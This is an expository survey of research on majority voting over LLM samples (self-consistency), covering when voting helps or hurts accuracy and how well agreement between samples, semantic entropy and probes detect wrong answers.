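Predictions of how often voting fails can be very wrong if they ignore differences in difficulty between questions. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined votes over 50 samples from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each. Single samples were right 47 to 55 percent of the time. If every question had that average accuracy and wrong answers were spread evenly over the other three options,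 a wrong answer would win at most 0.6 percent of these 50-sample votes. In the three sets of results they compared, wrong answers won 42 to 52 percent of the votes.

### Whether a fixed preference explains agreement on wrong answers

If samples are independent draws from a fixed answer distribution, that distribution should also predict how strongly the samples agree when the vote is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction. Their data contained several runs of most questions, where a run is one batch of samples followed by a vote. For each run that a wrong answer won, they did the following:

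1. They recorded the winning answer's share of the votes.
2. They set that run aside and used the other runs of the same question to estimate how often the model was right and how its wrong answers were distributed.
3. They simulated many runs of independent samples with those probabilities and kept the ones that a wrong answer won.
4. They calculated the winner's average share in these simulated runs.

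If the simulated agreement divided by the observed agreement is 1, a fixed preference for certain answers to each question accounts for all of the observed agreement. If it is below 1, the real samples agreed more than that preference predicts.

Zhang and colleagues collected their own samples from five open-weights models in Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. They ran each model on GPQA-Diamond and on 200 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, using one fixed procedure with four runs of 32 samples per question. All ten ratios fell between 1.001 and 1.056.

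The ratios are slightly above 1 because three runs give a noisy estimate of the model's preferences, and that noise makes the simulated votes a little too concentrated. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same analysis on artificial data from independent draws, the ratios were within 0.01 of those from the real data. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are therefore enough to explain how strongly these models' wrong samples agree. The test doesn't show why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

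The results differed for three sizes of GPT-4.1, with ratios of 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME, which leaves up to 41 percent of the agreement unexplained. Low accuracy doesn't account for the gap. The largest Qwen model was right in 22 percent of its AIME samples, within the GPT-4.1 models' range of 12 to 38 percent, but its ratio was 1.04.

But the GPT-4.1 samples came from an earlier public data set, in which 53 people had each written their own prompts. The run that Zhang and colleagues set aside could have had a different prompt from the runs they used to predict it. Suppose one prompt always produces the wrong answer 12 and another the wrong answer 15. The samples within each run would all agree, but an estimate that averages over the two prompts would give each answer a probability of one half and predict that the winner gets little more than half of the votes.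 The ratio would be far below 1 even though the samples for each prompt were independent.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simulation in which the preferred wrong answers could change from run to run. On AIME it produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed agreement, so variation between runs could more than account for the unexplained part. But the simulation overshoots by too much to describe the data accurately, and the researchers don't claim to have found the cause.

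The comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the sampling procedure, because every GPT-4.1 result comes from the data with many prompts and every open-weights result comes from the fixed procedure. The earlier data set also doesn't include the temperature or the exact version of each model. Sampling GPT-4.1 repeatedly with a single prompt would show whether the unexplained agreement remains.

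## Where voting has raised accuracy and where it has lowered it

Voting's reputation comes from 2022 experiments in which Wang and colleagues compared greedy decoding with a vote over 40 samples. The table gives their results for PaLM-540B. The last column shows the gain as a share of greedy decoding's errors, because a model that already scores 95 percent on a benchmark has little room to improve.

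| Benchmark | Form of answer | Greedy | Vote | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Number | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | 41% |
| SVAMP | Number | 79.0% | 86.6% | 7.6 | 36% |
| ASDiv | Number | 74.0% | 81.9% | 7.9 | 30% |
| MultiArith | Number | 94.7% | 99.3% | 4.6 | 87% |
| AddSub | Number | 91.9% | 93.7% | 1.8 | 22% |
| AQuA (algebra) | Multiple choice | 35.8% | 48.3% | 12.5 | 19% |
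| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | Yes or no | 75.3% | 81.6% | 6.3 | 26% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Multiple choice | 85.2% | 88.7% | 3.5 | 24% |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple choice | 79.0% | 80.7% | 1.7 | 8% |

Voting raised the GSM8K accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, from 60.1 to 78.0 percent. It raised the accuracy of UL2, a much smaller Google model, only from 4.1 to 7.3 percent. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero with both greedy decoding and voting.

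Voting has much less room to raise accuracy on GSM8K with later models. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, ran four models on 100 GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-v3.2 got 98 percent right with one sample, 99 percent with five and 98 percent with twenty.

Mehta's results for the other three models are hard to trust. With one sample, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 78 percent, no better than code-davinci-002 with voting in 2022. A limit of 1,024 tokens per solution may have cut some solutions short. Five votes raised GPT-5.2 to 90 percent, the only statistically significant change in accuracy among the eight that Mehta tested. Claude's reported score fell to 74.3 percent, which is impossible on a test of 100 problems. Claude generates each solution without access to the others, so producing several can't make it think longer about any one, contrary to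 Mehta's suggestion that it "overthinks."

Loo (2025) found similarly small gains on other benchmarks in *Reevaluating Self-Consistency Scaling in Multi-Agent Systems*. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98 percent on MATH-500 with one sample to 99.6 percent with 15. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 0.4 points, or one question in 250, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Loo also had another model read the solutions and pick an answer, which isn't quite a vote.

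### Hard science questions

Voting can lower a model's accuracy on most questions and still raise its average accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. But voting raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

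Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, if the gains are larger than the losses. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being right on each of six questions, where its most common answer is wrong, and a 60 percent chance on each of four others. Its average accuracy is 36 percent. A vote over many samples gets the six questions wrong and the four right, so it lowers accuracy on 60 percent of the questions but raises the average to 40 percent.

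When a wrong answer is the most likely one, the correct answer has less than half of the probability, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by no more than 50 points. With four options, the correct answer can be the most likely with only slightly more than a quarter of the probability, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. Bahuguna's results fall within these limits, with largest losses of 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and largest gains of 66 and 70 points, respectively.

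The headline percentages overstate the harm. If a model is right in 3 percent of its samples and voting reduces this to zero, the question counts as one that voting harmed. The percentages therefore mostly reflect how often each model's most likely answer was wrong.

Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form the hypotheses and registered them before analysing the other 151. On those 151, voting lowered accuracy on 60.3 percent of questions for Qwen and 65.6 percent for Llama, well above the registered minimum of 33 percent. Qwen's average accuracy on the 151 was 31.8 percent with or without voting, so its overall gain came from the 47 exploratory questions, which were easier.

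Chemistry had the highest share of harmed questions for both models:

| Subject | Questions | Harmed, Qwen | Harmed, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 19 | 36.8% | 42.1% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| Physics | 86 | 50.0% | 67.4% |

Bahuguna doesn't offer an explanation for the differences, and 19 biology questions are too few for a reliable estimate.

These results come from one benchmark and two small models that don't write out long chains of thought as reasoning models do. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Bahuguna tried to add three reasoning models, but the hosting service didn't offer one of them, and the other two often ran out of tokens before answering. It is still unknown how often voting harms stronger models on such questions.

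### Rules for choosing when to vote

A program could avoid these losses by drawing only one sample on questions where the most common answer is wrong. Using the answer key, Bahuguna chose the best number of samples for each question and reached 48.6 percent accuracy for Qwen and 44.0 percent for Llama. These figures are too high because the same samples determined both the choice and the score. Bahuguna estimates the realistic gain over a single sample at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

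Without the answer key, a program needs another signal, and Bahuguna's first rule used agreement among samples. It drew eight samples, accepted the most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. Its accuracy was 36.8 percent for Qwen and 31.2 percent for Llama, 0.1 percentage points below always voting over 64, but it used about a third fewer samples. None of the 22 versions Bahuguna tried was meaningfully more accurate than a fixed vote.

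This is unsurprising given how the rule works. It returns the most frequent answer whether the vote is small or large, and it uses a large vote only when the samples disagree. If a wrong answer is the most likely one on such a question, the correct answer may still have a substantial chance of winning a small vote, and a larger vote reduces that chance.

The second rule used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If the average entropy of four solutions was low, the program accepted their most common answer, and otherwise it voted over 64 samples. Bahuguna tested this on the 151 questions and again found no real improvement over always voting. A typical solution had about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the average mainly measured how predictable the prose was.

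Bahuguna then looked at the answer token alone, using new samples from Qwen. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, Qwen was nearly certain of the letter it gave, typically assigning it at least 780 million times the probability of the next option. The reasoning before the letter had apparently settled the answer. Among samples for the same question, Qwen was no more certain of correct letters than of wrong ones, so its certainty doesn't show which sample to trust, although Bahuguna didn't build a rule from it.

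Bahuguna also used Chen and colleagues' analysis to reconstruct a method for estimating the best number of votes from a few samples. It seemed to beat a simpler baseline, but the advantage depended on which samples the program happened to draw. Bahuguna now describes the result as unsupported.

### Long documents

Long inputs can cause systematic errors because models use information from some parts of a text more reliably than from others. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short!*, Byerly and Khashabi (2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, on seven sets of tasks with texts averaging about 3,600 to 18,400 words. Choosing from eight samples at a temperature of 1 did significantly better than greedy decoding in only 3 of the 56 combinations of model and task set.

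Of the seven task sets, only QuALITY used an ordinary vote. It has multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words. Voting didn't significantly help any model on it and significantly hurt at least three, including GPT-4o. For the other six, GPT-4o read the eight outputs and picked one as the best, so some losses may come from its poor choices. The higher temperature may also have made individual samples worse than the greedy answer.

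In a more controlled test of the effect of position, Byerly and Khashabi placed one document containing the answer at the beginning, middle or end among 10, 20 or 30 documents. With 30 documents, Qwen2.5-7B was about 15 points less accurate when the answer was in the middle than when it was near either end. When models only had to identify the right document, accuracy fell by about 40 points if that document was in the last third. With the document at the end, all eight samples missed it in nearly 60 percent of cases, so no way of choosing among them could have given the right answer.

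Byerly and Khashabi conclude that position makes the samples' errors correlated, but independent samples would show the same pattern because they all have the same documents in the same order. Doubling the samples to 16 improved question answering by less than one point. Changing the temperature affected overall accuracy but not the pattern across positions. Placing the question before the documents, after them or in both places changed accuracy at identifying the document by up to 20 points, but models still did much worse with later documents.

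### Varying the order, wording or language

In those tests, every sample for a question used the same document order. A program could instead shuffle the documents before each sample, so the answer's position varies between votes. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a model is right 80 percent of the time when the relevant document comes first, 40 percent when it is in the middle and 50 percent when it comes last. If the order is random, the model is right about 57 percent of the time, so a majority vote over many samples picks the right answer wherever the document originally was.

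Shuffling can also lower accuracy. If the three rates are 80, 30 and 30 percent, the average is 47 percent and a vote over many samples fails, even when the document originally came first and voting without shuffling would have succeeded. Shuffling therefore makes a fixed error removable only if the correct answer is the most likely one on average across the orders. Byerly and Khashabi leave remedies that account for position to future research.

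*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) examines combining paraphrases of the written instructions that robots follow. This replaces the bias of one wording with the average bias of several, which helps only if those biases are small or cancel out. In the experiments, the paraphrases had larger biases than the original instruction, and these didn't cancel. Running four wordings also took about three times the computing resources of running one.

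Wang and colleagues found that voting across altered prompts raised accuracy less than voting across answers sampled from the same prompt. Google's LaMDA-137B scored 17.1 percent on GSM8K with greedy decoding. Voting over 40 orderings of the worked examples in the prompt raised this to 19.2 percent, and voting over three different sets of examples raised it to 18.6 percent. Voting over 40 sampled answers raised it to 27.7 percent. Each altered prompt supplied only one greedy answer, so these results don't show what combining prompt changes with sampling would do.

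Asking the question in several languages has had mixed results:

- *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (2025) used MGSM, a set of school maths problems in 11 languages. Google's Gemma2-9B scored 90.8 percent with one vote per language, 2.8 points more than with ten votes in English. Some languages lowered the score.
- *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) compared equal numbers of samples on GSM8K. Spreading them over eight languages was better for Qwen2.5 from 16 samples upwards but slightly worse for Llama 3.1.
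- *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-72B on GPQA. Voting over randomly chosen languages was less accurate than voting over paraphrases or plain repeats. The best combination of languages did about as well or better, but finding it requires the answer key.

Rewording a question also leaves many errors of more recent models unchanged. Bahuguna describes an experiment by another Zhang and colleagues (2026), who gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several rewordings of each finance question. The models answered about nine in ten correctly. Of their errors, 60 percent had a consistency score of at least 0.8 across the rewordings, and 77.7 percent of those were the same wrong answer every time. A vote over the rewordings would therefore repeat at least about 47 percent of all the errors.

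*When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) proposes voting when the samples agree and rewording the problem when they keep disagreeing. This may help with unstable answers, but if every sample contained the same error, the samples would agree and the problem would not be reworded.

### Restarting a solution partway through

A program can also keep the question the same and test how easily each answer changes. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each solution off after three quarters of its tokens and had the model write the rest again. Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones for all five reasoning models tested, on each of four sets of difficult maths and science problems. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad-level science problems, correct answers reappeared 66 percent of the time and wrong ones 22 percent.

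Giving more weight to answers that reappear can overturn a wrong majority. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the correct one has a probability *p*. If the original and the new ending give different answers, each answer gets the same weight and they cancel out. The result then depends on the pairs that match, and the correct answer wins a large vote if

*p* × 0.66 > (1 − *p*) × 0.22.

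This is true whenever *p* is above 25 percent, whereas an ordinary vote needs *p* above 50 percent. The calculation assumes that the average rates apply to the question at hand, which may not be the case. The difference was also much smaller for NVIDIA's Nemotron2-9B on the same science problems, at 45 percent for correct answers and 37.5 percent for wrong ones. Across all the tests, the weighted vote typically needed less than a quarter of the tokens to match the accuracy at which ordinary voting levelled off.

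### Tasks without a single short answer

Answers to some free-text tasks can be split into parts that a program can count. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) had models correct each sentence eight times, and a program kept only the edits that appeared in enough of the versions. They chose the threshold using separate sentences that had already been corrected. The idea is that a missing article has few possible corrections, while unnecessary changes to style vary from one version to the next.

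On website text with few errors, Llama-3.1-8B did best when an edit was kept only if it appeared in all eight versions. The share of its edits that were correct rose from 19.8 to 37.9 percent, but the share of real errors it fixed fell from 61.5 to 33.1 percent. The overall score, which gives more weight to avoiding wrong edits, rose from 22.9 to 36.9. A model already trained to avoid unnecessary edits didn't improve. On a test that also rewards changes for fluency, voting lowered the same score for two of three models.

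For code, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* programs works. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) explains that pass@k requires only one success, whereas a vote also depends on how the wrong answers are split. A model that writes a working program in one attempt out of 100 can have a high pass@100, but a vote would almost never choose that program.

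### What predicts a gain

Voting over many samples helps only where the correct answer is the most common one, which is more likely when the wrong votes are split among many possible answers. In the 2022 results for PaLM-540B, voting removed 22 to 87 percent of the errors on problems with numerical answers and 8 to 26 percent on those with fixed options. AQuA requires calculation but offers fixed options, and voting removed 19 percent of its errors, less than on any of the numerical benchmarks. AQuA was also the hardest benchmark for the model, so the fixed options may not explain the difference.

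Long calculations give a model more chances to slip, and different slips often lead to different answers. Wang and colleagues found that voting raised LaMDA-137B's score on GSM8K by 10.6 points when the model wrote out its reasoning in sentences, but by only 1.5 points, from 5.0 to 6.5 percent, when it wrote bare equations. They attribute the smaller gain to the shorter solutions, which leave less room for variation. The model was also much less accurate with equations, so the correct answer was probably the most common one on fewer problems.

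Voting can also help on questions that need little calculation. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, divided the MMLU test into questions that need symbolic reasoning and questions that mainly need factual recall. Voting improved accuracy on both parts, although chain-of-thought prompting alone mainly helps with reasoning. With GPT-4o, they reached 89 percent accuracy on the whole test.

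A model's starting accuracy isn't enough to predict how much voting will raise it. PaLM-540B started at 35.8 percent on AQuA and gained 12.5 points, while Qwen2.5-7B started at 34.2 percent on GPQA Diamond and gained 2.7. Both benchmarks are multiple choice, but GPQA's wrong options were designed to be plausible, which makes a model's wrong samples more likely to have the same answer.

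## What agreement between samples says about correctness

Even when a vote returns a wrong answer, disagreement among the samples can be a warning. In the earlier made-up question, where 50 percent of samples give one wrong answer and 40 percent give the correct one, a large vote returns the wrong answer, but about half the samples disagree with it. A program that measures this disagreement can decline to answer, pass the question to a person or ask a stronger model. Bahuguna's rules, however, only chose between a small vote and a large one.

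Detecting errors requires a score that tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, such as the winning answer's share of the votes. Researchers usually measure how well a score separates the two by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1.

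### Semantic entropy

Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared their meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
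3. Calculate the entropy over the groups, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the probability.

The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to its text. A simpler version counts the answers in each group and works about as well.

Suppose a model answers ten times that the capital of Australia is Canberra (six answers, in various wordings), Sydney (three) or Melbourne (one). Then

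*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

The entropy is zero when all ten answers have the same meaning and reaches its maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when all ten have different meanings. If six answers were Sydney and three were Canberra, the entropy would still be 0.90, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

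Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for one person's birthday.

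They excluded systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model repeats because it learned a misconception from its training data. But their tests counted every wrong answer, so the 0.79 reflects some errors of these kinds. They took the good result as evidence that arbitrary errors made up a large share of models' errors at the time.

The method does much worse on questions that target misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, using five samples per question. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than correct ones (0.115 against 0.060), but both were close to zero.

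Grouping by meaning can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only the year. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) had a similar problem with a question about the capital of Australia in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*. Nearly all the samples named Canberra, but several added invented details about the city, which pushed the entropy to its maximum. They solved this by extracting a short final answer from each sample before grouping.

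With that change, they tested Google's Gemma-3 1B on 250 GSM8K word problems. A vote over ten samples was right 37 percent of the time, but the entropy separated right votes from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87. When they passed the 56 percent of problems with the highest entropy to the 12B version of the model, overall accuracy rose to 52.8 percent. Passing on the same number of randomly chosen problems gave 43.5 percent. In a separate comparison, five samples detected errors as well as ten did, while three were somewhat worse.

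A high AUROC may show only that samples disagree more on questions that look hard. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy scored 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs, but the number of digits times the number of operations, which can be computed without a model, scored 0.84 and 0.83. On GSM8K, the corresponding measure of difficulty, the number of steps in the reference solution, scored only 0.65. Disagreement on GSM8K therefore did contain information about the model's errors.

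### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan and colleagues studied the errors this method is least suited to. They took a model's greedy answer and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if any sample differed.

Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends partly on luck and sampling settings. A wrong answer with a 95 percent probability has a 46 percent chance of appearing in all 15 samples, and one with a 99 percent probability has an 86 percent chance. Lowering the temperature makes self-consistent errors more common. *HACK* (2025) found that more of the Mistral models' false answers looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

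Tan and colleagues tested four types of error detector:

- **Token probability** is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.
- **P(True)** is the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true or false, which makes it a very short form of self-critique.
- **Semantic entropy** used ten samples.
- **A probe** is a small neural network that predicts whether an answer is correct from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Training a probe requires answers that someone has already marked.

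They tested each detector separately on the two kinds of error, with the same number of errors in both tests. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

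Semantic entropy's score fell the most, from 0.88 to 0.46. Across all four models and both question sets, its score on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

Much of this fall follows from the definition. Suppose every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, as do 92 percent of correct answers. A randomly chosen correct answer then ties with a self-consistent error 92 percent of the time and looks less reliable the other 8 percent, so the AUROC is 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46. The definition also makes semantic entropy look better on inconsistent errors, because it selects those errors for disagreement between samples. The declines for P(True) and the probe are more informative, since neither measures agreement between samples.

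Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Disagreement between samples therefore reveals a smaller share of a large model's errors than of a small model's.

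Tan and colleagues improved the detection of self-consistent errors by adding a probe on a second model. Llama3.1-70B shared only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, so a different model might have information that the first lacks. They gave the second model the question and the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.10.

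Larger second models helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3B Llama model raised this to 0.845, and using a 70B one instead raised it to 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination used none of the first model's hidden states. Unlike semantic entropy, this method needs answers marked as correct or incorrect and access to the second model's internal states.

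In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal in the scores that the first model gives to tokens before they are converted into probabilities. The conversion discards the overall level of the scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Among questions on which all samples had the same meaning, this level distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

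### High agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined agreement on harder questions, using the GPT-4.1 data that Zhang and colleagues later reanalysed. The 53 participants, from a graduate computer science course, sampled GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions on GPQA Diamond and AIME. They drew 50 samples per run at temperature 1, 265,000 in total.

Ding compared the winning answer's share of the votes with whether that answer was correct. The rank correlation was positive for every combination of model, prompt type and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. Because correctness has only two values, the correlation might not reach 1 even if vote share perfectly separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement, which also suggest a useful but unreliable sign of correctness.

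The largest model's samples agreed most often, but their agreement was the least reliable sign of a correct answer. On GPQA, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77 percent of runs, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those runs. GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought prompting reached this level of agreement in 59 percent of runs and was wrong in 28 percent of those. In a smaller test of Anthropic's models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, the error rate at high agreement was 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 percent for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6.

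Many of GPT-4.1's errors also persisted when different people ran the same question with their own prompts. On 28 percent of the GPQA questions, every run had at least 80 percent agreement between samples, but at most 30 percent of the samples were correct. Bad luck in sampling can't easily explain this, although Ding notes that a few questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

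Some of the agreement between samples came from the position of the answer options. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, with the correct answer at each letter equally often, and sampled each one with its options in the original order and in two shuffled orders. Shuffling reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer from 50 to 29 percent, and that of GPT-4.1 from 46 to 39 percent. With so few questions, these drops could be partly chance. But GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in all three orders on only 35 percent of questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56 percent. Both models also chose option D only about 15 percent of the time, whatever answer it contained.

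In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) found more than 50 percent inconsistency across prompts on benchmarks such as the medical test Med-HALT. They conclude that methods for detecting hallucinations detect consistency rather than correctness.

Even without position effects, multiple choice limits how well agreement can predict correctness, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) calculates the highest possible AUROC for a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random. Gemma-3-12B gave the correct option in 39 percent of its usable GPQA samples. Under this assumption, it knew 18 percent of the answers and guessed the rest, so 53 percent of its correct answers were lucky guesses. No score can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the AUROC can be at most 0.47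 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.735. Agreement between the model's samples had an AUROC of 0.605. On MATH-500, where guessing rarely works, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

The course data come from varied prompts and lack records of model versions and temperature. The participants may also have shared code, so their runs may not have been fully independent. Zhang and colleagues found that in 30 of the 5,300 runs, the recorded majority answer wasn't the one with the most votes. That is too few runs to affect the main results.

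Ding repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini with known model versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples for each of 48 questions. Average agreement was again higher for GPT-4.1, at 89 percent compared with 82 percent for GPT-4.1 mini, but both models' majority answers were right 48 percent of the time. The test was too small to show whether agreement was also a worse guide to correctness for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1 mini.

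### What to infer from unanimity and disagreement

If all the samples agree, how likely is the answer to be correct? Let *c* be the share of questions on which the winning answer is correct, *a* the chance that the samples are unanimous on such a question, and *s* the share of all questions with a self-consistent error. Bayes' rule gives

P(correct | unanimous) = *ca* / (*ca* + *s*),

P(correct | not unanimous) = *c*(1 − *a*) / (*c*(1 − *a*) + 1 − *c* − *s*).

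Suppose a model's vote is correct on 70 percent of questions, and its samples are unanimous on 80 percent of those it gets right. The table shows how the result depends on *s*.

| Questions with a self-consistent error | Correct if unanimous | Correct if not unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97% | 33% |
| 10% | 85% | 41% |
| 25% | 69% | 74% |

The vote is equally accurate in every row, but unanimity is strong evidence in the first and slightly misleading in the last. Unanimity makes it more likely that an answer is correct only if correct answers are unanimous more often than wrong ones. Here, that stops being true when *s* reaches 24 percent, because 80 percent of wrong answers are then unanimous, the same share as for correct answers. Frequent agreement also isn't a sign that agreement is reliable, since the samples agree most often in the last row, on 81 percent of questions compared with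 58 percent in the first.

The next table applies the same calculation to Ding's GPQA results with a lower threshold, counting agreement of at least 80 percent as high.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Winning answer correct, all runs | 48% | 58% |
| High agreement when correct | 83% | 73% |
| High agreement when wrong | 71% | 39% |
| Correct if agreement is high | 52% | 72% |
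| Correct if agreement is lower | 35% | 38% |

High agreement between samples barely changes the chance that a GPT-4.1 answer is correct, because it is almost as common for wrong answers as for correct ones. It is more informative for GPT-4.1 mini, where it is nearly twice as common for correct answers and raises the chance of being right from 58 to 72 percent.

Unanimous samples are much stronger evidence of how the model tends to answer a question than of whether that answer is correct. If ten out of ten samples agree, a user can be 95 percent confident that the model gives that answer at least 74 percent of the time for that prompt. With 50 out of 50, the figure is 94 percent. More samples are then unlikely to change the result of the vote, whether the answer is correct or a self-consistent error.

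Disagreement between samples shows that the model's answer depends on chance. This is a reason to check the answer, but it may still be right. In Ding's data, more than a third of the most common answers with lower agreement were correct. Sending such questions to another model helps only if that model is better at them. When Ding simulated passing low-agreement GPQA questions to larger models, the best accuracy was 36 percent, compared with 40 percent for always using GPT-4.1 mini.

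*s* can't be estimated from the samples alone, so someone has to mark a set of unanimous answers. If 15 out of 100 are wrong, the true error rate for unanimous answers is probably between 9 and 23 percent. This estimate applies only to the same model, prompt and kind of question. In Ma and colleagues' tests, unanimous answers from Qwen3-8B were correct 75 percent of the time on TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions, but only 56 percent on a set of factual questions in Chinese. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, the figures were 86 and 77 percent.

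## How model size and reasoning change the mix of errors

Larger models make fewer errors than smaller ones, and models usually make fewer when they reason before answering. Whether voting can remove the remaining errors depends on how many of them are random slips. Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether size and reasoning make errors more random. One found that errors become more random as reasoning gets longer, another that larger models' answers vary less, and a third that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike.

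### The variance share

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error on each question into squared bias and variance, the two terms of the classical formula. They then calculated how much of the total was variance:

variance share = Σ variance / Σ error, with both sums taken over all questions.

They call this share "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same errors every time and 1 if the errors come entirely from variation between samples. To apply the formula to multiple-choice questions, they treated each sample as a set of probabilities over the options. They mainly measured error as the negative logarithm of the probability that a sample gave to the correct option.

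The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included GPQA, MMLU, questions about a model's attitudes to its own safety, and SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software. The experiments used at least 30 samples per question.

The variance share was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, so a second comparison split the samples for each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had a higher variance share than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate. On SWE-bench, attempts with more actions also had a higher variance share.

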